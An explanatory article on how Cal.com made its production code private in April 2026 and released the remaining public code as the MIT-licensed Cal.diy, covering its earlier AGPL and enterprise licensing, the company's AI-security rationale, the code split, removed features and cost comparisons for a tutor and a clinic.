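# Cal.diy, the open-source edition of Cal.com after the company closed its code in 2026

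## Cal.com's public code before April 2026

Cal.diy is an open-source program for booking appointments that anyone may download, change and run on their own server. It is based on Cal.com, a scheduling product that a company of the same name developed in public for five years. On 14 April 2026 the company made its production code private, removed the commercial features from the code that stayed public, and renamed that public code Cal.diy. The company said it did this for security, because AI tools had made it much easier to find flaws in public code. Critics suspected other motives, and the news site FOSS Force called Cal.diy a crippled edition that let the company keep its open-source credibility. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on how open Cal.com was before the change.

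### A Calendly that people could run themselves

Scheduling software replaces the emails people exchange to find a time to meet. The organiser connects a calendar and sends a link, the invitee picks a free slot, and the software adds the appointment to everyone's calendar. The best-known product in 2021 was Calendly, which had just raised $350 million at a $3 billion valuation, according to VentureBeat's *Open source Calendly alternative Cal.com promises greater data control*.

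Peer Richelsen and Bailey Pumfleet started their rival that year under the name Calendso. According to the company's *Connect a billion people by 2031 through calendar scheduling*, Richelsen did so because every existing tool was closed and none would fit inside another company's product. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the public code to 22 March 2021. In April the founders presented Calendso on Product Hunt, a website where visitors vote on new products, and it finished as product of the month, as Wright reported in *How this open-source Calendly alternative rocketed to Product of the Day* (2021). The founders renamed it Cal.com in September, once they had secured the domain. Richelsen also announced the first free plan on the company's own servers in *Calendso rebrands to Cal.com and launches v.1.0*, a post dated 2022 that describes the events of September 2021. The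 plan covered one type of appointment; until then every hosted customer had paid $12 a month. Version 1.0 came out on 15 September 2021.

Openness was Cal.com's main selling point. On the project's front page, the company called it "the open source Calendly successor" and promised users control of their own data. Pumfleet told VentureBeat that many companies could not use any other product on the market because they could not run it themselves or inspect it, and that this mattered most in health care and government. Investors accepted the argument early, and OSS Capital led the company's first round, which raised $7.4 million. On a page about its transparency, *The most public private company*, Cal.com wrote that "all source code is open-source on GitHub", but the licences made this claim inaccurate.

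### Two licences in one repository

A repository holds a project's code and the full history of its changes. Cal.com kept its repository on GitHub, where most open-source projects publish their work. A fork is a separate line of development that starts from a copy of existing code. Self-hosting means running software on one's own server instead of using the maker's hosted service.

The licence on published code determines what people may do with it. The MIT License allows almost any use, including in closed products, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. The GNU Affero General Public License, or AGPL, requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to make the source code available to its users.

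Calendso began under the MIT License. In 2021, Pumfleet announced a move to version 3 of the AGPL in *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition*. The project was growing fast, and he wrote that big technology companies had "devoured" MIT-licensed projects before. Under the AGPL, a competitor could still run Cal.com as a service but would have to share any improvements to the code.

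In the same post Pumfleet announced that the company would publish its Enterprise Edition, the code for features that large customers pay for, such as single sign-on (one company login for many programs). He called this "open-sourcing" the edition, but nobody could use the code to host their own version of the service without first obtaining a licence from the company. Such code is usually called source-available, meaning that anyone may read it but it lacks the freedoms of an open-source licence. The company adopted that term itself in April 2026, writing in *Cal.com v6.4* that the code of its commercial edition had been "source-available" and would now be closed.

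Cal.com described its model as open core, in which a business gives away the basic code and sells extra features under a commercial licence. In its README (the introductory page of a repository) of March 2026, the company put the open share at 99% and the commercial share at 1%, but didn't explain how it had calculated the figures. It also said that, as a rule of thumb, "singleplayer" functions, which one person uses alone, fell under the AGPL, and "multiplayer" functions, for people working together, fell under the commercial licence.

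Code in a folder called "ee", for Enterprise Edition, had a commercial licence, and everything else was under the AGPL. *Enterprise Edition* (2021), a snapshot of the folder from October 2021, already contains a separate licence file, last changed on 21 September, so the two-licence arrangement is about as old as version 1.0. The company said the folder was for all the paid features of its hosted plan. One of the first things in it was code for taking payments through Stripe, a card processor.

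The folder later moved. Self-hosters asked on GitHub, in the thread *Self-hosted free license*, what the free version left out, and were told that the whole repository was AGPL except for one folder, "packages/features/ee". The code for version 2 of the API, the interface through which other programs read and make bookings, later included another enterprise folder with its own licence file, which Boris Mann, who self-hosts Cal.com, links to in his notes. In *Cal.com*, Mann also quotes the licence's central clause, which says the software "may only be used in production" by those who accept the company's subscription terms and hold a valid Enterprise Edition subscription "for the correct number of hosts". Production means real use, as opposed to development and testing.

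| Part of the public repository | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the enterprise folders | AGPL, version 3 | *Self-hosted free license* |
| "ee" (October 2021) | Commercial | *Enterprise Edition* |
| "packages/features/ee" (later) | Commercial | *Self-hosted free license* |
| "apps/api/v2/src/ee" (later) | Commercial | Mann |

### Was the product ever wholly open source?

Outside reviewers doubted that the division between folders left a complete open-source program on one side and only optional extras on the other. "Is it really FOSS?", a website that checks whether products marketed as free and open-source software (FOSS) deserve the name, last reviewed Cal.com on 8 June 2025 and gave it the middling verdict "issues exist". The site's review, *Cal.com*, contains several complaints, some stronger than others.

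The most serious problem the reviewers found was that the AGPL code appeared to depend on the commercial code, so the application would not work as provided from the open code alone. If an AGPL module calls a function in an enterprise folder, deleting that folder to keep only the free code breaks the program. Each AGPL file would still be open source, but a user could not assemble the files into a working Cal.com without first rewriting those connections.

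The reviewers' finding is not proof, because they wrote "appears", named no files, and warned that they work by hand and without legal expertise. But it fits the later README of *Cal.diy*, in which the company describes the project as a fork with all the commercial code removed and contrasts it with Cal.com's open-core model. If the finding is right, the product that people downloaded was never wholly open source, even if the commercial share was small. The short MIT period was no exception, at least by its end, because Pumfleet describes the enterprise code as closed until its publication.

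The reviewers also objected that the README mentioned the AGPL without making the extra licences clear. This is only partly fair. A copy of the README that contains the wording they criticised, Best of JS's *Cal.com (formerly Calendso)*, also has a paragraph on open core and a table of what each licence covers. But it ends with a second licence notice in which the company mentioned only the AGPL, so a reader who skipped to the end would have been misled.

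Their other objection was correct. The older README, *Cal.com (formerly Calendso)*, told people to copy the code into a public repository, and to buy a commercial licence if they wanted a private one. The AGPL has no such rule. It lets people keep private copies indefinitely, and requires them to share the source only if they distribute the program or let others use a modified version over a network. A table further down the same README showed that the AGPL allows private copies. By March 2026 the company had replaced the instruction with a more accurate sentence about network users, but its documentation for paying customers, *Enterprise*, listed the "ability to keep your repo private" as a benefit of a licence. Some self-hosters may therefore have bought a licence, or avoided Cal.com, because of a restriction that did not exist.

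### What self-hosters could run without paying

People could still install the free version on a private server. The README of March 2026 contains full instructions for doing this from the source code or with Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs. The company listed the enterprise licence key as optional. After installation, the first user filled in their details on a setup page, and the booking page was ready. According to the company's table, the AGPL also allowed commercial self-hosting, so a tutor or consultant could take bookings from paying clients through a free installation. The company offered no support for it.

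The free installation could also connect to many other services. The company gave instructions for Google and Microsoft calendars, Zoom, and several customer databases such as HubSpot. The person running the server had to register with each service and obtain credentials, but did not have to pay Cal.com.

The table in Best of JS's copy of the README had a long commercial column, although commercial code made up only 1% of the total. The column included teams, organisations, single sign-on, payments, video, workflows (automatic reminders and follow-ups) and "users", an entry the company did not explain. The table was not reliable in every row. It listed video as a paid feature, but the same README had instructions for self-hosters to connect Daily, the service behind Cal.com's video calls, and Mann notes that self-hosters can simply add their own Daily key.

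Self-hosters had trouble telling which features were free. In *Self-hosted free license*, one who had installed the program could not find a way to add people and asked whether the free version was limited to one user. Another asked why everyone was "so secretive and evasive" about a simple question. The company eventually pointed to the enterprise folder, which is little help to someone who does not read code, and promised a written comparison.

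Every download included the enterprise code, and in 2021 Cal.com relied largely on trust to keep people from using it without a licence. The program showed a licence banner until the person running the server set a configuration value to "agree". (For a time the banner wrongly told people to enter "I Agree".) By about January 2026 the checks were stricter, at least for the API. A customer called chopsol reported on the forum of Cloudron, a service that helps people run their own servers, that version 2 of the API rejected every request with a message about an invalid or missing licence key. The thread, *No access to APIv2 due to missing licence key*, shows that chopsol had a licence and took it as known that the API required one. Cloudron's staff first reported a bug to Cal.com, then suggested that the web address for checking licences had changed. If they were right, even a paid installation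 on a private server depended on a machine that Cal.com controlled.

The team features were expensive for a small group. Mann lists prices of $15 per user a month for teams and $37 for organisations, and adds that a paid self-hosting licence required at least 30 users. If the team price applied to that licence, an office of five would have paid $450 a month.

The free self-hosted Cal.com was a capable booking system for one person, though the limits of what it included were unclear. Self-hosters who had never paid could read the code for the team and organisation features but had no right to use it in production. They therefore lost less in April 2026 than the length of the commercial list suggests, which bears on the charge that the company crippled the open-source edition. Sharma's *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse* (2026) quotes one Reddit user's impression in the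 first days that Cal.diy looked "almost exactly the same" as the company's free tier.

### The size of the project on the eve of the change

By the spring of 2026, Cal.com was one of the better-known open-source applications for the general public. GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as a bookmark and a mark of approval. Cal.com had a little over 6,200 stars when it took that name in September 2021. A copy of the company's GitHub page from 22 March 2026, *Cal.com, Inc*, shows 40,659 stars and 12,263 forks. On 15 April, the day after the announcement, Ecosyste.ms counted 41,161 stars and 12,609 forks for the same repository, by then named Cal.diy. A fork is any personal copy of a project on GitHub, and people commonly make one just to propose a small correction, so the number of forks is not a count of rival products.

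Sharma puts the number of contributors at 947. Richelsen wrote in the post on the new name that most of the twelve people then on the team had contributed to the open code before they joined. According to the README, the company's paid engineers wrote the enterprise features. Volunteers had therefore worked mainly on the AGPL part. The company required a contributor agreement, a contract that gives a project's owner rights over the code outsiders send in.

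It's FOSS reported in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* that the version Cal.com ran for customers had also diverged from the public code before the announcement, and that the company had rewritten core systems, including its handling of logins and data.

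## How the code was split in April 2026

When Cal.com announced the change on 14 April 2026, its engineers were already maintaining two repositories, the public one and a private one. Bailey Pumfleet wrote the announcement, and the head of engineering explained the technical side the next day.

### The reason Pumfleet gave

Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave "one simple reason: security". He wrote that breaking into an application used to take a hacker with years of experience and plenty of time, and that people never had the patience to find every flaw. Now, he argued, anyone can point an AI model at public code and have it search all of it systematically. He compared publishing the code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault".

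According to Pumfleet, several startups had begun to sell AI vulnerability scanners, but each scanner found different vulnerabilities. Even if the company ran the same tools first and fixed what they found, no single result could establish that the code was safe. He described a choice between staying open, with a growing risk to customers' data, and closing the code to reduce that risk, which he wrote was "not a perfect solution".

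He said more about this in May at Web Summit, a technology conference in Vancouver. He appeared with the head of the networking company Tailscale, who later published the transcripts. According to apenwarr.ca's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), Cal.com was running six AI scanners in parallel, and "they all find different things". So even with these scanners, the company did not know how many flaws remained.

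In the April post, Pumfleet illustrated the danger with a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel", which an AI model had found and turned into working attacks within hours. It's FOSS specified that the flaw was in OpenBSD, one of several operating systems in the BSD family, and that the model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenBSD's developers have since repaired the flaw, so the search left the public code safer, though this does not weaken Pumfleet's point about speed. In Vancouver he said Mythos worried him in particular because Anthropic was restricting access to it and Cal.com did not have it. In the second transcript on apenwarr.ca, he says that something may exist that could "completely break" his code, and that he has no good way to defend against it. He also feared that a Chinese company would release an equally capable model for anyone to download.

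Pumfleet also relied on a figure from Huzaifa Ahmad, the chief executive of the security startup Hex Security, who had said that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit than closed-source ones". Cal.com passed the statement to the press, and Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* reproduces it. In Vancouver, Pumfleet inferred that closing the code could make Cal.com five to ten times harder to hack. That doesn't follow even if the figure is right, because it compares open programs with closed ones and is little evidence of what happens when a company closes code that attackers had been free to copy for five years. Neither man explained where the figure came from.

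In the same post, Pumfleet wrote that the company still cared deeply about open source and would release Cal.diy, "a version of our codebase", under the MIT License for developers, hobbyists and anyone who wanted to experiment. He also mentioned that the production code differed from it in its rewritten handling of logins and data. An attacker who studied the public code would therefore learn less about the version that held customers' bookings, but people who installed Cal.diy would also miss the company's latest work on two of the most sensitive parts of the program.

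Pumfleet ended by saying he hoped Cal.com could "one day" return to open source as the security situation changed. He gave no date or condition for a return.

### What customers and the public heard next

On Wednesday 15 April, Pumfleet published a LinkedIn post headed "Open source is dead". He added that the company had never expected to make such a statement, according to FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026). This was a much broader claim than he had made in the blog post, which was about the risks to one company and its customers.

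Pumfleet was milder in an interview with the technology news site ZDNet, which Slashdot excerpted the same day. He said that Cal.com still loved open source and would open its code again if the situation changed. He also gave a more practical reason for closing it: "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company." This is partly an argument about effort, since a company that publishes its code has to keep up with everyone who examines it. His co-founder Peer Richelsen said that open source had always relied on people to find and fix problems, and that AI attackers were now exploiting its transparency.

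Cal.com announced the change more calmly to existing customers in Milos Puac's *Changelog*, the monthly feature update for version 6.4, where it came second, after an item about how the founders met. Puac wrote that the company was relaunching "all free and open-source code" as Cal.diy, for self-hosting only and at the user's own risk. The commercial edition's code, until then "source-available", would become closed source. He said people using Cal.com on the company's servers would notice no difference in their accounts, and called the move "primarily a license change only".

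The description was fair for those customers. It was less accurate for people who ran the public code themselves, because the company also removed features from that code. Cal.diy lacks routing forms, which direct a visitor to the right person, and tools for large organisations, although the same update advertised improvements to both.

Puac was also more precise than Pumfleet, who wrote of "five years as open source champions" without distinguishing the AGPL code from the enterprise code.

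### Separating the code

Keith Williams wrote in *Moving to closed-source* that the engineers divided the product using a branch, a parallel line of work inside a repository. The branch was in the private repository, and they kept it in sync with the main branch of the public one. A branch like this lets a team prepare a large change privately while ordinary work on the public code continues.

The engineers used the branch to find the commercial code. Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built, can list every line that differs between two versions of a project. Williams wrote that comparisons against the branch showed the team exactly which code to separate out.

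Then they removed that code, which took more than deleting the enterprise folders. To remove the automatic reminders and follow-ups, for example, they also had to remove references to them in the API, shared libraries and the booking process. This supports the suspicion at "Is it really FOSS?" that the open code depended on the commercial code, since an optional feature would not have been referenced in so many places.

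Before the handover, the team made sure that the branch passed all of GitHub's automated checks, which typically build the program and test it whenever someone proposes a change. Williams wanted the community to receive a working codebase "from day one". The company then renamed its GitHub repository from calcom/cal.com to calcom/cal.diy. It also replaced the AGPL with the MIT License, which Williams considered a better fit for a product meant to be as permissive as possible.

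The tests that connect to Google and Stripe stopped running after the handover because they need credentials, and the public repository had to get new ones. Williams expected the new maintainers to add these soon, after which the tests would restart automatically. Until then, a change that broke the connection to Google could pass every remaining check.

The private repository needed its own automated jobs, which GitHub calls workflows (unrelated to the Cal.com feature of that name). Williams counted 53 in the public repository and 62 in the private one, but did not explain the difference. The team had to edit nearly all the existing jobs because they contained the old repository's name in web addresses, file paths and deployment steps. Several then failed because GitHub lets a job read public code automatically but requires explicit permission for private code.

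### Security fixes in both directions

While the company maintained the public and private repositories side by side, its engineers fixed each flaw in whichever repository they first found it, then copied the fix to the other.

Williams gave six examples, several involving third-party software that Cal.com uses. The team updated axios, a library for sending web requests, to close critical flaws listed as CVEs (numbered entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws). It also updated handlebars, a library for filling in text templates, because of another critical flaw.

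Other repairs were to Cal.com's own code. One made it harder for an attacker to trick the server into sending requests to itself. Another kept attackers from forging the step in which a user returns to Cal.com after giving it access to an outside account. A third stopped users from reaching other people's records by changing an identifier in a request.

These examples qualify Pumfleet's statement that the production code had "significantly diverged". Engineers can copy a fix from one program to another only where both still have the same flaw in much the same place. Logins and data handling may well have differed by April, but the two codebases clearly still had much in common. A flaw found in Cal.diy could therefore also exist in Cal.com, at least in code that neither side has rewritten since.

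Williams described the exchange of fixes in the past tense and promised nothing for the period after the handover. He wrote that the aim had been to give the community a secure starting point by treating the public repository as "a production codebase, not an afterthought". But in the *Cal.diy* README, the company recommends the program strictly for "personal, non-production use" and leaves the risk with the user. The two statements are compatible if the company was vouching only for the code's condition on the day of the handover, but a self-hoster who read only Williams's post could easily have expected a longer commitment.

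### Which one is the fork?

In the *Cal.diy* README, the company calls the project a fork of Cal.com. This is an unusual use of the word, because a fork normally starts at a new address without the original's stars or followers, while the original stays where it was. In April 2026, Cal.com's engineers moved their work on the commercial product to the private repository, and the public repository stayed in place under a new name.

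Cal.diy is the old repository under a new name, so it kept everything the project had built up in public, including its stars. Old links continued to work because GitHub redirects them when an owner renames a repository. A copy of the page from 31 May shows 16,437 commits, or recorded changes, going back to the years when the repository held the whole product.

Because the commit history was preserved, anyone can still get the old code by going back to an earlier commit, as one user pointed out in a discussion titled *Cal.diy* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The same user thought that nothing in the licence prevented people from using it. That is right for the AGPL code, but not for production use of the enterprise folders. Attackers can also still read everything Cal.com published before the split, so the company could hide only the code that stayed in the private repository.

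The name misled some people about who was behind the project. One participant on Hacker News planned to move two companies' subscriptions from Cal.com to Cal.diy or something similar, and hoped Cal.com would go out of business. Another suggested checking first who maintained Cal.diy, and the first later replied that the owner didn't matter as long as the code was open. A third had not realised that the two were connected, and guessed that Cal.com had made its own fork before the community could. None of the company's posts confirms that guess, but an independent fork would have had to compete with an official one that already had the stars and incoming links.

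### The new maintainers and the paying self-hosters

The company handed the public repository to former interns, while its own engineers would concentrate on the commercial product. As maintainers, the former interns would decide which proposed changes to accept, so whether the project stayed usable would depend largely on their time and judgement. Williams wrote that they had built real features at Cal.com, reviewed colleagues' code and tracked down faults in the live product. That experience is useful because a codebase of this size would take a newcomer a long time to learn. He did not name the former interns or say how many there were or whether anyone would pay them.

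It's FOSS described the result as a community-maintained project with no official backing from Cal.com. However, the repository still belongs to the company's GitHub account, so the company can rename it, archive it or change who may approve code. The company had also trained the first maintainers. In April, "community-maintained" therefore described a plan more than an existing community with its own leadership.

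Businesses that paid to run the enterprise edition on their own servers needed another way to get the code once it was no longer public. Puac told them that they would receive invitations to the private repository, and AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift* also reported the move. New customers who want the same access have to ask the sales department. Cal.com therefore depends on customers with access to keep their copies of the production code safe.

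Paying self-hosters could still read and run the full product, but they now had to package each new version themselves. One user in the Hacker News discussion quoted an email in which Cal.com said it would stop providing ready-made Docker images to the public. "Your team will need to build the image yourselves", it said. The email also asked the recipient not to use Cal.diy, which was not meant for enterprises. It seems to have been about the enterprise edition, because the Cal.diy README of 31 May still points to a Docker image.

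## What Cal.diy keeps and what it lacks

Cal.diy is still a complete booking system for one person. Cal.com removed nearly everything that lets several people share bookings. It also removed automatic reminders, which somebody working alone would miss too. El Haddad (2026) checked the code in September and called Cal.diy "a single-user scheduler" in *6 Open-Source Calendly Alternatives You Can Self-Host (2026)*.

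### What stayed in the public code

According to Williams, Cal.diy kept the core scheduling logic, the booking process, the app store and version 2 of the API. The scheduling logic compares the organiser's calendars with their working hours and offers visitors the times that are left. Organisers set up "event types", which are templates for appointments such as a 30-minute phone call or a one-hour lesson.

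OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software, lists functions in detail in its late November 2026 entry, *Cal.com*. Organisers can leave gaps between appointments, limit the number of bookings, require minimum notice and set different hours on particular dates. They can offer repeating appointments, let several people book seats in the same session, and take payments through Stripe or PayPal. Cal.diy connects to Google, Outlook, Apple and Exchange calendars, among others, and to video services including Zoom, Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Jitsi.

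The app store holds these connections, over 100 of them according to Factory's *Cal.diy*, a wiki that software generated from the public code. El Haddad found the apps for Google Calendar, Office 365, Zoom, Google Meet and Stripe still in the repository in September. Cal.diy also has webhooks, which are automatic messages to another program whenever someone makes, changes or cancels a booking. Self-hosters can send these to automation tools such as Zapier or n8n to rebuild some of what Cal.com removed.

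People who had never paid may have gained access to version 2 of the API, which used to need a licence key. The company says in the *Cal.diy* README that everything works with "no Cal.com account or license needed".

### What the company removed

Williams lists twelve groups of removed features, and teams and organizations are the largest. A team on Cal.com is a group of people who take bookings together, and an organization is a company account that contains several teams. Without them, Cal.diy has no shared availability, team bookings or rules about what each member may do. It also lacks attributes, which are labels on staff such as location or department, and segments, which are groups an administrator forms by filtering on those labels.

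Routing forms ask visitors a few questions and use the answers to direct them. When Hanrahan announced the forms for Cal.com in 2022, he said a business could also use them to send unsuitable visitors to another page. In the same post he announced workflows, for which the organiser picks a trigger, such as a cancellation or a set number of hours before an appointment, and an action, such as an email or text message to the visitor.

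Cal.com removed instant booking and the AI phone feature from Cal.diy. Instant booking lets a visitor with an urgent request skip the calendar, and Cal.com immediately rings the team members who are available, as the company explains in *AI agents*. The AI phone feature makes and receives calls to arrange, confirm and follow up on appointments. According to the research firm Sacra, a customer sets it up by writing instructions for the voice agent and giving it a phone number.

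Several other removals matter mainly to larger companies. Staff can no longer log in to Cal.diy through their employer's system using SAML, a single sign-on standard, although they can still use a password, Google or Microsoft. Cal.diy also lacks Insights, a set of dashboards about bookings, and the booking audit, which kept a log of them. Impersonation, also removed, let an administrator use the program as if logged in as another user, which helps when that user reports a fault.

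The enterprise interface consisted of smaller features, including the licence setup pages, billing, compliance document downloads, premium usernames and AI translation. Most of these have no purpose in a program that nobody pays for. Cal.com also removed version 1 of the API, so anyone whose software relied on it has to adapt that software to version 2.

The table compares Cal.diy with the company's hosted plans. The plan names come mainly from *Choose your Cal.com subscription*. The audit log entry comes from *Scheduling that runs your business, not just your calendar*, and the AI phone call entry comes from an older price page, *Simple pricing based on your needs*.

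| Function | Cal.diy | Cheapest Cal.com plan that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Event types, availability rules, calendar connections | Yes | Free |
| Video and other app connections | Yes | Free |
| Payments through Stripe or PayPal | Yes | Free |
| Repeating appointments | Yes | Teams |
| Webhooks and API v2 | Yes | Plan unclear |
| Automatic reminders | No | Free with standard text, Teams with custom text |
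| Team booking, including round-robin | No | Teams |
| Routing forms | No | Teams |
| Insights | No | Teams |
| Attributes | No | Organizations |
| Instant booking | No | Organizations |
| SAML single sign-on | No | Organizations |
| Booking audit | No | Organizations |
| AI phone calls | No | Enterprise |
| Impersonation | No | Plan unclear |

Cal.diy has one clear advantage in this table. It offers repeating appointments for free, while users of Cal.com's hosted service have to upgrade to the Teams plan to get them. But Cal.com has kept developing its private code. In *Cal.com v6.6*, the company announced one of the largest redesigns in the product's history, including a live preview of the booking page as the organiser edits it.

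### Did all the free features remain?

Williams wrote that "all free features remain in Cal.diy". This is mostly true of the features self-hosters had a right to use without paying, though routing forms are probably an exception. But Cal.diy lacks some features of the free plan on Cal.com's own servers.

Reminders are the clearest counterexample on the hosted service. Cal.com once made workflows free for individuals, but withdrew them because spammers used them to send phishing emails, as Richelsen explained in *Changes to Workflows* (2025). Within days he partly reversed the decision, writing in *Yet Another Change to Workflows* that free users could again send reminder emails as long as they did not change the text. The free plan still includes email and SMS notifications, but customising them requires Teams. Cal.diy has no workflows at all.

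A smaller example is importing event types from Calendly, which Cal.com also advertises on its free plan. El Haddad searched the Cal.diy code for an importer and found none.

Williams also wrongly described the removed features as ones that "only apply to Cal.com as a managed service". On Cloudron's forum, chopsol mentioned using workflows on a self-hosted installation with a paid licence.

For self-hosters who did not pay, the answer depends on which licence covered each feature in the old repository.

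**Teams** were at least partly enterprise code from early on. A December 2021 snapshot of the enterprise folder, *Enterprise Edition*, contains a change called "Even Better Teams". But the software may not have enforced the licence on that folder. A later snapshot of *Enterprise Edition* shows that Cal.com's engineers restricted team billing to the hosted service in February 2022, so a self-hosted copy did not charge for extra members. *Cal.com Pricing Teardown*, an older review of the company's plans, noted that Teams could be free for self-hosters. Some people therefore probably ran team booking for free without a clear right to it, then lost it in April 2026.

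**Workflows** were enterprise code according to the company, which lists them among the "EE-only features" in the Cal.diy README. chopsol also called them an enterprise feature. But self-hosters could easily have thought otherwise, because the old README, which survives in the copy from Best of JS, gave step-by-step instructions for sending reminders through SendGrid (email) and Twilio (text messages), and those instructions did not mention a licence.

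**Routing forms** were probably licensed under the AGPL. Williams calls them an "app-store package", which would put them outside the enterprise folder and so, according to *Self-hosted free license*, under the AGPL. Cal.com called them a "free app" in *How to use Routing Forms for online appointment booking*. The hosted service charged for them, but under the AGPL a self-hoster could have used them commercially without paying. This is an inference from where the code was, and the forms may have needed enterprise code to send visitors to a team. If this inference is right, Cal.com removed a free, open-source feature, and Williams's statement is wrong even for self-hosters.

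The evidence on **version 1 of the API** is weaker. It was a separate application, so the same rule about folders would have put it under the AGPL. But chopsol counted API keys among the enterprise features, and the commercial folder in version 2 was already an exception to the rule. Self-hosters probably needed a paid licence to use version 1. If so, the switch to a freely usable version 2 was an improvement, apart from the work of adapting older programs.

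### Is there still round-robin booking?

Round-robin booking splits appointments among several people. A visitor picks a time from a shared page, and the program assigns someone who is free, either in turn or by priorities the team has set.

Some descriptions of Cal.diy still include team features. Factory's wiki lists round-robin assignment and managed event types, which are templates that an administrator controls for other people. The blog post *Cal.diy* on tmfnk.pages.dev lists round-robin and collective meetings, which several hosts attend together, but its comparison table marks teams as removed.

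These descriptions are almost certainly wrong. Williams wrote that the company had removed team creation, team availability and team booking flows, and round-robin needs all three. El Haddad checked the project five months later and reported that it had neither round-robin nor collective events. QuantiMeet's operators, who run an independent hosted service built on Cal.diy, told customers that both functions went live on 3 October 2026, several weeks after the service's beta opened. They would be very unlikely to announce this if Cal.diy already had both functions.

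Factory's mistake probably comes from leftover code. Its wiki treats the database definition of an event type as the "single source of truth" for what an organiser can offer. If Cal.com deleted the team features but left their fields in the database, software that reads the code would find round-robin there even though users couldn't switch it on.

In a post on the discussion network Lemmy, a former customer, neon_nova, described paying Cal.com $15 per user a month for its simple round-robin, so that clients could book a service from one calendar and any contractor could do the work. The customer had hoped that Cal.diy would include teams for free, but found that the company had "just removed it from the project instead".

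### A tutor working alone

An online tutor, for example, can use Cal.diy to create one event type for a trial lesson and another for a weekly hour, leave ten minutes between lessons, and refuse bookings made less than a day ahead. Pupils pay through Stripe when they book, and the lesson appears in the tutor's Google Calendar with a Zoom link. The tutor can also offer six seats in one session for an exam class and put the booking page on their own website.

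The main gap is reminders. Pupils get an email when they book, but Cal.diy has no workflow to remind them the day before. The tutor could connect a webhook to n8n and have it send a message 24 hours before each lesson. Someone who already runs a server could manage this, but the setup also has to handle lessons that pupils move or cancel.

The software would be free, but the tutor would pay for the server and for Zoom or any other services that charge. In September, El Haddad found no ready-made Docker image, so installing Cal.diy meant building it from source. Running a tutoring business on Cal.diy would also go against the company's advice not to use it in production, although the licence permits it.

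Cal.com's free hosted plan would be easier because there is no server to look after, and it includes unlimited event types, payments and standard reminders. El Haddad concludes that for one person it removes most of the cost argument for self-hosting. But this tutor would have to pay for repeating weekly appointments, which the hosted service offers only from the Teams plan, at $12 a month billed yearly. A tutor who wants to keep pupils' data on a private server also has good reason to choose Cal.diy.

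### A clinic with five staff

A small physiotherapy clinic, by contrast, needs two features that Cal.diy lacks. It wants one booking page for its five practitioners, with each patient going to whoever is free, and automatic reminders so that fewer patients miss appointments.

The clinic could give each practitioner a separate account. One installation can hold several accounts, and the README describes a test setup with five. But patients would then see five unconnected booking pages, and if one practitioner was fully booked, they would have to try another's page. If the clinic instead connected all five calendars to one shared account, an appointment with one practitioner would block that time for all of them.

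El Haddad suggests putting a separate form tool, Formbricks, in front of the booking links, so that a patient with a knee injury gets the right specialist's page. This replaces simple routing, but the form does not take into account who is free. A developer could use the API to search all five calendars and assign the bookings, but that would mean rebuilding the team feature that Cal.com removed.

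On Cal.com's hosted service, the Teams plan covers both needs. Toolradar's *Cal.com Pricing 2026* (2026) puts the cost for five users at $60 a month on yearly billing, or $720 a year, based on prices it confirmed on 21 November. This figure accounts for minimum seat numbers, so a team of five does not have to buy extra seats. Toolradar could not confirm the price for monthly billing. *Cal.com Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* gives the same $12 seat price, dated 10 November, and describes it as a 25% saving. That implies $16 per user on monthly billing, or $80 a month for the clinic.

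An American clinic might need a more expensive plan. Cal.com lists its compliance check for HIPAA, the US law that protects medical information, only on the Organizations plan and above. That plan costs $28 per user per month on yearly billing, so five users cost $140 a month, or $1,680 a year.

| Option for the clinic | Shared booking | Automatic reminders | Price for five users |
|---|---|---|---|
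| Cal.diy | No | No | Free, plus a server |
| Cal.com Teams, yearly billing | Yes | Yes | $60 a month |
| Cal.com Organizations, yearly billing | Yes | Yes | $140 a month |
| Cal.com on the clinic's own server | Yes | Yes | On request |

The cost of running the full product on the clinic's own server is much less certain. In *Manage an enterprise license key*, the company told self-hosters to buy an Enterprise plan key from its sales department, but it publishes no price for that plan. Mann's undated note, *Cal.com*, gives a minimum of 30 users. If that minimum still applies and each seat costs as much as on the Teams plan, the clinic would pay $360 a month, six times the hosted price, for 30 seats when it needs only five. The actual quote could be higher, because Enterprise is the company's top plan.

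The clinic also has choices outside Cal.com. El Haddad recommends Easy!Appointments, a free, self-hosted program that handles multiple staff members and services, syncs with Google Calendar and sends email notifications. QuantiMeet charges CA$10 a month for a team of any size and now advertises round-robin booking, but it was still in beta in September and has no workflow builder.

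## The change of licence from AGPL to MIT

The MIT licence lets QuantiMeet add round-robin booking to Cal.diy, sell the result as a hosted service and keep its additions private. Under the AGPL, which covered most of Cal.com's public code until April 2026, QuantiMeet would have had to offer its users the source code. Cal.com moved its own product to a proprietary end-user licence, FOSS Force reported.

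### What each licence requires

Copyright law forbids people to copy or change someone else's program without permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance. The AGPL and the MIT License both allow commercial use and private changes, but under different conditions.

The AGPL is a "copyleft" licence, which means that anyone who passes on a copy of the program must supply the source code and keep the same licence on it. The older GPL has the same rule, but the rule has little effect on web services, whose operators never give anyone a copy. Section 13 of the AGPL covers this case by requiring anyone who modifies the program to prominently offer the complete source of the modified version, free of charge, to everyone who uses it over a network. When Pumfleet announced the move to the AGPL in 2021, he quoted a statement by the Free Software Foundation, which publishes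 both licences, that this requirement is the "sole substantive difference" between them.

Section 13 of the AGPL doesn't apply to a service that runs the program unmodified. Pumfleet also quoted the analytics company Plausible, which wrote that competitors could not sell a changed version "without contributing those changes back to the original project". That is slightly wrong, because a competitor has to offer the changed code only to its own users, not to the original developers. Cal.com could usually have obtained the code by becoming a user of the competitor's service.

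The owners of pretalx, a program for planning conferences, license it under the AGPL but waive section 13 for people who accept some extra terms. The waiver does not cover anyone who offers the program to others as a service, which is the use Pumfleet was worried about.

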